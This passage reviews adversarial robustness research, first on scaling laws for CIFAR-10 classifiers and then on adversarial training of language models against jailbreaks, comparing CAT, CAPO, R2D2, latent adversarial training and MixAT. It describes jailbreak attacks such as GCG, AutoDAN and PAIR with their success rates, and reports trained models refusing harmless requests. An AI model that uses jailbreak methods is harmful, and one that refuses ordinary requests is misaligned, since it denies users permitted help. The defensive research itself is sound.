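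$$\text{robust accuracy} = 125.75\% - 74.96\% \times L.$$

This is accuracy under a 40-step attack, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

They also counted the computation used in training. Each image takes as much as 27 forward passes: 20 for the ten attack steps, one for the clean prediction that TRADES uses, and six for the training step on the clean and attacked images. Ordinary training takes three, so this recipe requires nine times as much computation. For Wide ResNets, the total is about 7,822 × N × D operations.

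The 2019 TRADES network had about 46 million weights and trained for 76 epochs, which by this formula took roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The 2023 record took about 2.1 × 10²⁰, and the 2024 record about 1.4 × 10²¹. The 2024 record used about a thousand times as much compute as TRADES and scored 20.6 points higher under AutoAttack. These estimates leave out the compute used to train the generators and produce the images.

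Even after a thousandfold increase, a university group with a few H100s could repeat the record run, because the starting point was low. At the processor speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume elsewhere, the run would take a single H100 about six weeks, though real training is slower than this theoretical speed.

### Spending the same compute better

The equation also gives the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more images. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so four times the compute should roughly double each. With the worst images, most of the extra compute should go to the network.

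By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large and processed too few images in training. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less training compute. They also used the full 2023 amount of compute to train a network less than a third of the size. By the compute formula, this network processed about 340 million images instead of 100 million. It scored 71.59%, almost a point more than the 2023 record.

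The table shows what the equation predicts for three networks at an FID of 1.65:

| | 2023 record | Same compute, smaller network | 2024 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 267 million | 79 million | 366 million |
| Images seen | 100 million | 340 million | 500 million |
| Loss from limited network size | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Loss from limited images | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Floor | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
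| Predicted accuracy (40-step attack) | 70.8% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Measured accuracy (AutoAttack) | 70.69% | 71.59% | 73.71% |

The predictions are close, though slightly low after allowing for the stronger test attack. One likely reason they are low is that all three training sets also included real CIFAR-10 images. Real images aren't essential, however. Another of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

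The floor makes up most of the loss in every column, and better images can lower it, but a larger network or more images cannot. The equation predicts that the 2023 network would reach 74.3% with images from a generator with an FID of zero and no extra training compute. That would be a larger gain than the 2024 record made with about seven times the compute. With images at an FID of 6.79, the 2023 network's predicted accuracy would fall to about 65%. Much of the progress since 2021 therefore depended on better generators, which other researchers had developed for making pictures.

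### The predicted ceiling

With perfect images, the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%. With the best images Bartoldson and colleagues had, it is 0.56, or about 84%. If the equation is right, no amount of compute would take their recipe past these limits.

Progress toward the limit would also be slow. According to the equation, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. From the 2024 record, the next tenfold increase would add about 2.4 points, and each later one would add less.

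Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 roughly 3,000 years. The fitted constants imply a network of about three trillion weights trained on 45 trillion images.

This calculation extrapolates the equation to four billion times the compute of the largest run used to fit it, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The prediction for the 2024 record was successful, but that record took only about six times as much compute as the largest fitted run.

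The ceiling also depends on the choice of equation. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three approaches and describe their conclusions as similar. All three imply that the 2023 network was too large, but their long-range predictions differ. For 10²⁵ operations and the same set of images, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79% on the straight line above.

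The lowest loss comes from a simple power law with no floor. That loss is already below 0.56, the main equation's floor for those images, so the two equations cannot both be right. The plateau results partly from choosing an equation that has one. The third approach also has a floor, but with perfect images it is 0.52, which gives a ceiling of about 87%.

Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. The line fits the observed runs well, but it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero, so it has to bend somewhere. The equation also describes only one recipe and one family of networks. It is good evidence that simply enlarging the 2024 recipe is a slow way to gain robustness, but the figures of 90% and 3,000 years are much less certain.

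### Attacked images that fool people

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the clean versions.

The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 images the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would get 85.31%.

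Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, and some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for humans rises to 96.46%.

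This finding weakens the argument that a perfect robust classifier must exist because small changes don't affect what people see. A change of 8 brightness levels sometimes does affect what people see, at least in images of 32 × 32 pixels. The finding also shows the limits of measuring distances between images of different classes, as Yang and colleagues did, since an attack can make a horse look like a dog without bringing the image near any particular photograph of a dog.

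The human figure of 90% is rough. Three colleagues are a small sample, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean images, so the attack doesn't explain all their errors. The attack was aimed at the network, and images designed to fool people would probably lower human accuracy further. The assumption about the other 7,371 images is also generous. So 90% is closer to an upper limit on human robustness than to a measurement of it. Its agreement with the predicted ceiling of 89.8% may be a coincidence, especially since the third equation gives 87%.

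### A different network

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a change of architecture can improve the trade-off between computation and robustness. Their smaller transformer needs 56% as much computation per image as the 2023 record network and has a third of the weights. After 2,000 epochs it scored 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for the older network.

Earlier transformers had done poorly on CIFAR-10, and this one needed several adjustments. The usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, gave a clean accuracy of only 75.06%, while a newer one, Lion, gave 94.35%. Switching to Lion made almost no difference for a Wide ResNet. The transformer also worked best with a TRADES penalty of β = 3 instead of 5.

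Wu and colleagues trained their larger transformer for 10,000 epochs, and it reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is 1.3 points above the 2024 record, although they claim a gain of 3.9 points by comparing it with an older result of 71.07%. RobustBench did not list the network in April 2026.

Most of the larger network's gain over the same team's smaller one came from compute. It trained for five times as many epochs, and each training step took 3.25 times as long, so it used about 16 times as much processor time and scored 3.7 points higher. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as in the work of Wang, Pang and colleagues, the long run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors, and the run that beat the 2023 record took under three hours.

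### Scale without adversarial training

Large datasets might also make networks robust without any adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used attacks that need no access to the model, such as drawing geometric patterns over a picture or changing its style, and set no limit on the size of the change.

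The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. On average, it fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. Across the full range of dataset sizes, the fitted line falls from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger drop, 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so neither trend separates the effect of data from the effect of model size.

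Image quality mattered here too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on carefully selected images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

These results are only weak evidence about robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, because none of the attacks tested uses the model's gradients. An ordinary network can be robust to patterns and changes of style and still fail completely under PGD. The results do suggest that extra data helps only a little in this setting too. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models were generally more robust to AutoAttack on ImageNet.

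### Do generated images inflate the scores?

Pan and Yao object that using hundreds of millions of generated images blurs the boundary between training and test data, which could make networks look more robust than they are. They cite their earlier paper with two colleagues, *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), on whether similarity between generated and test images gives a network an unfair advantage.

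If the generator was trained only on the training images, it cannot have copied the test images. Generated images would then resemble test images because both resemble the training set, and a classifier is supposed to learn from that resemblance. But the advantage of generated images may be specific to CIFAR-10, because the generator reproduces the look of this dataset's photographs and the test images come from the same source. The gains from a lower FID don't show whether the advantage would extend to other photographs, since FID measures closeness to the dataset and not to photographs in general.

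A new test set would help to decide between them. Researchers could collect photographs of the same ten classes from another source, shrink them to the same size and attack the published networks on them. All the networks would probably score lower, but if scores fell much more for those trained on generated images than for those trained on the original 50,000, the current scores would overstate the lead of the networks trained on generated images.

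Pan and Yao make a stronger case that the leaderboard cannot show which training method is best, and they exclude extra and generated images from their own benchmark for this reason. The 2024 record still uses the TRADES loss from 2019. A better loss tested on a small network without generated images would rank far below that record.

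## Cheaper adversarial training for language models

Adversarial training again took a lot of compute when it was applied to language models, because text is discrete. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer one anyway. Training against jailbreaks has the same min-max form as training against altered images, but the attack can't change text in small steps, as it can by making a pixel slightly brighter. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the attack can only replace one token with another.

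An attack on text therefore has to run the model on many candidate prompts to find one that works. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) say that one attack by GCG, a common method, takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. They describe R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, as the first adversarial training method to make language models resist a range of attacks. R2D2 uses a much shorter GCG search, but still needs 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes per adversarial example.

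### FreeLB

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Embeddings, unlike tokens, can change by any amount, so an attack can perturb them with gradient steps. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) combines such attacks with the gradient reuse of free training. Like YOPO, it changes the perturbation at each of the K attack steps but updates the weights only once, using the average of the K weight gradients. Each attack step is therefore computed for the current weights.

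This takes K passes per batch, almost as many as the K + 1 that PGD-K takes. FreeLB is "free" only in that it gets K training gradients for roughly the compute of a PGD attack.

Zhu and colleagues also noticed a problem with dropout, which switches off random units during training. If different units are off at each step, each step attacks a slightly different network. Keeping the same units off for all K steps raised the score on a grammar task from 69.3 to 71.1.

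They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security. FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base, a small language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. With images, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. They measured robustness only to changed embeddings, so their results don't show whether the models are also robust to changed text.

### Continuous adversarial training

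Xhonneux and colleagues tested exactly that with CAT, short for continuous adversarial training. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Take ten gradient steps that change the request's embeddings to make the harmful reply more likely. The change δ to each token's embedding has to stay within a budget.
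2. Hold δ fixed and compute a loss that falls when the safe reply becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
3. Add the ordinary training loss on normal conversations, with a prompt x_u and a good reply y_u. There are seven of these for every harmful request.
4. Update the weights.

If f_θ(y | x) is the probability of reply y after prompt x, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

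The middle term has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful reply's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers its logarithm by 4.6, and so does every further hundredfold cut. This term tended to dominate training and produce models that refused ordinary requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues removed almost all of its effect once it fell below a threshold.

### How much cheaper it is

The table counts forward and backward passes separately. The numbers of adversarial examples follow from the published batch sizes.

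| | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 |
| Adversarial examples in the whole run | 64,000 | 6,240 |
| Total passes, including training | 165.6 million | 234,000 |

By this count CAT needs about 708 times fewer passes. A factor of ten comes from making fewer adversarial examples, which leaves about 69 for the cheaper attack. (The headline figure of 299 compares R2D2 with CAPO, a second method from the same paper.)

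Estimates of how much less running time CAT needs than R2D2 vary widely. The times per update that Xhonneux and colleagues measured imply 871 processor-hours for R2D2 and 42 minutes for CAT, a factor of about 1,250. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, list 128 processor-hours for R2D2, as its developers reported, and 13 for their own CAT run, a factor of only about ten. Pass counts probably exaggerate the difference, since a processor can test many candidate prompts at once, while CAT's ten steps have to run one after another.

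### Robustness and refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their models with GCG, which adds text to the request, and with AutoDAN and PAIR, which produce more natural-looking prompts. The attack success rate is the share of 40 harmful requests that the model answers under attack, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The second column shows how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered.

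| Model and training | Harmless answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

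(The paper's own table labels the second row CAPO, but its text attributes the result to CAT. The text also gives 40% for PAIR on R2D2.)

Training against changed embeddings also made the models more robust to attacks in real text, most clearly GCG and AutoDAN. Against PAIR, it hardly helped Mistral-7B and did not help Phi-3-mini at all. The attacks during training were essential, because the same kind of fine-tuning without them left GCG's success rate almost unchanged.

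The trained models also became less useful. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, Zephyr-7B fell from 7.28 to 5.51 with CAT, and the R2D2 model scored 5.74. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", probably because the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands.

Standard tests can miss such refusals because they leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. When Xhonneux and colleagues included it, CAT refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions and R2D2 refused 308, while the original Zephyr-7B refused none.

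### CAPO

CAPO drops the normal conversations and uses the original model f_θ₀ as an anchor. It minimizes

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

Here h measures how far training has shifted the balance from the harmful reply to the safe one. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. If the safe reply is now three times as likely as in the original model and the harmful one a third as likely, h is log 9, or about 2.2. This is above the target, so the loss rises if the model moves further towards refusal. CAT has no target for h and relies on cut-offs and normal conversations.

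CAPO's perfect scores on Phi-3-mini did not carry over to every model. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, reran CAPO training with the public code. The average success rate across four kinds of attack was 0% on Llama-2-7B, 23% on Zephyr-7B and 44% on Mistral-7B.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs values inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so attacks there might act more directly on the causes of harmful replies. They perturbed the embeddings and four layers spread through the network, choosing the perturbations to make a particular harmful reply likely.

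On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the most successful attack's rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Ordinary refusal training, without attacks, had already lowered these two attack success rates to 3.9% and 13.5%. No Llama-3 run perturbed only the embeddings, so these figures don't show how much perturbing the hidden layers contributed.

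On Llama-2-7B, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times less processor time. Sheshadri and colleagues found jailbreaks by hand for their own Llama-3 model.

### MixAT and a harder test

Dékány and colleagues counted a harmful request as answered if the plain request or any of six kinds of attack succeeded. AutoAttack scores image classifiers the same way. They also measured the share of 250 harmless requests that each model answered, using a set designed to reveal excessive refusals.

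| Training | Zephyr-7B: any attack succeeds | Zephyr-7B: harmless answered | Llama-3-8B: any attack succeeds | Llama-3-8B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | 90% | 98.0% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | – | – |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent, retrained | 97.5% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Latent, released model | – | – | 40% | 63.6% |
| MixAT | 15% | 74.0% | 25% | 40.0% |
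| MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15% | 47.6% |

CAT looks far weaker here than in its original tests. Part of the difference comes from PAIR, which succeeded on 42.5% of requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B, while Xhonneux and colleagues had reported 10%. Against R2D2, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests here, while they had reported 60%. The two groups disagree about which model resists PAIR better, so a single PAIR score is weak evidence.

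MixAT, their own method, starts half of its embedding attacks from a reworded version of the harmful request instead of the original. The rewording covers changes in phrasing that small changes to the embeddings can't reach. Combining rewording and an embedding attack in one example worked better than alternating between them. Alternating left 22.5% of requests open to attack on Zephyr-7B. As with images, the examples had to be generated against the current weights. When Dékány and colleagues generated them all in advance against the original model, the share of requests open to attack on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

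A MixAT run on Zephyr-7B cost about $11 and a CAT run $20, but MixAT made only 300 updates and CAT made 760. Each MixAT update took about 50% longer than a CAT update. Adding GCG examples to a tenth of the training mix cut the remaining failures on Zephyr-7B from six requests to three and raised training time from about two hours to 16.

Dékány and colleagues claim that MixAT offers the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness. That holds on Zephyr-7B, but on Llama-3-8B MixAT answered only 40% of the harmless requests, fewer than CAT. The released latent model answered 63.6% but was less robust than MixAT, so neither of these two is clearly better. They could not reproduce the latent model's robustness with its public code.

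### Why changed embeddings protect against changed text

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied this in a model simple enough for proofs. A linear transformer reads a series of solved regression problems and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, an attacker changes the embeddings of the solved problems by up to ε. During testing, the attacker changes the last few solved problems themselves. Fu and Wang proved an upper bound on the error under the test attack, and the bound falls as ε grows.

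Part of the reason is that, in this model, a matrix turns inputs into embeddings, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches changes in different directions. If the largest is 2, changing an input by 0.5 moves its embedding by at most 1, so training with ε = 1 covers that change. The bound is better when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore added to CAT a penalty on the variance of the singular values, and report a better balance of robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks.

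Real attacks on text don't fit this account as well. Xhonneux and colleagues allowed changes of 5% to 7.5% of an average embedding's size on their 7B models, while replacing a token with an unrelated one usually changes the embedding by far more. Zhu and colleagues called their embedding attack strictly stronger than any attack on text, but that is true only without such a limit. The theorem supports the idea that robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it doesn't explain why training with such small changes is enough to stop most GCG attacks.

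### Giving hard examples more weight

WARDEN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the same attack but changes how training combines the losses L₁, …, L_B in a batch. It minimises their highest weighted average over all weights that stay close to equal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of their plain average. Example i then gets a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ/c), so a smaller c favours hard examples more strongly. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the hard example gets 33% of the weight if c is 5 and 71% if c is 1. The best version recalculates c for every batch.

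CAPO cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44% to 21% and barely affected harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the rate from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

These tests used four kinds of attack but did not include PAIR or the other automated rewriting attacks, which defeated CAT most often. Against Dékány and colleagues' retrained CAT version of Zephyr-7B, the same four kinds succeeded only 3% of the time on average, but at least one attack from their full set succeeded on 67.5% of requests. WARDEN may therefore have the same weakness despite its low average attack success rates.

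### Adaptive attacks and overfitting

The strongest tests of image defences came from researchers who redesigned their attacks for each defence. Language model defences have had less of this testing. Xhonneux and colleagues tried an attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, whose earlier work includes GradAlign and AutoAttack. The attack succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini and on none after CAT or CAPO training. However, Xhonneux and colleagues used the attack's published settings and did not adapt it to continuous training.

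They also checked for masked gradients by removing the limit on changes to the embeddings. The attack then broke every model, as expected if gradients can still guide it to the models' errors. An attacker can also try the same prompt repeatedly. When Dékány and colleagues sampled ten replies per prompt from their Llama-3 model, making the sampling more random left the average success rate about the same but made at least one harmful reply more likely.

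The closest thing to overfitting in these experiments is that a model learns the style of its training requests as well as their content, and so refuses harmless commands. This differs from robust overfitting because the model becomes less useful, not less robust. Detecting robust overfitting would require measuring attack success on new requests throughout a long training run, but the results above come from finished models.

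Catastrophic overfitting would be most likely in single-step training, which Xhonneux and colleagues tried once. CAPO with one attack step reduced GCG's success rate on the small model Gemma-2B from 70% to 7.5%, while the ten-step version reduced it to 17.5%. They tested the single-step model only with GCG, which relies on gradients. Image classifiers that had collapsed also looked robust under one kind of attack, so this model still needs testing with many-step attacks on its embeddings and with attacks that don't use gradients.
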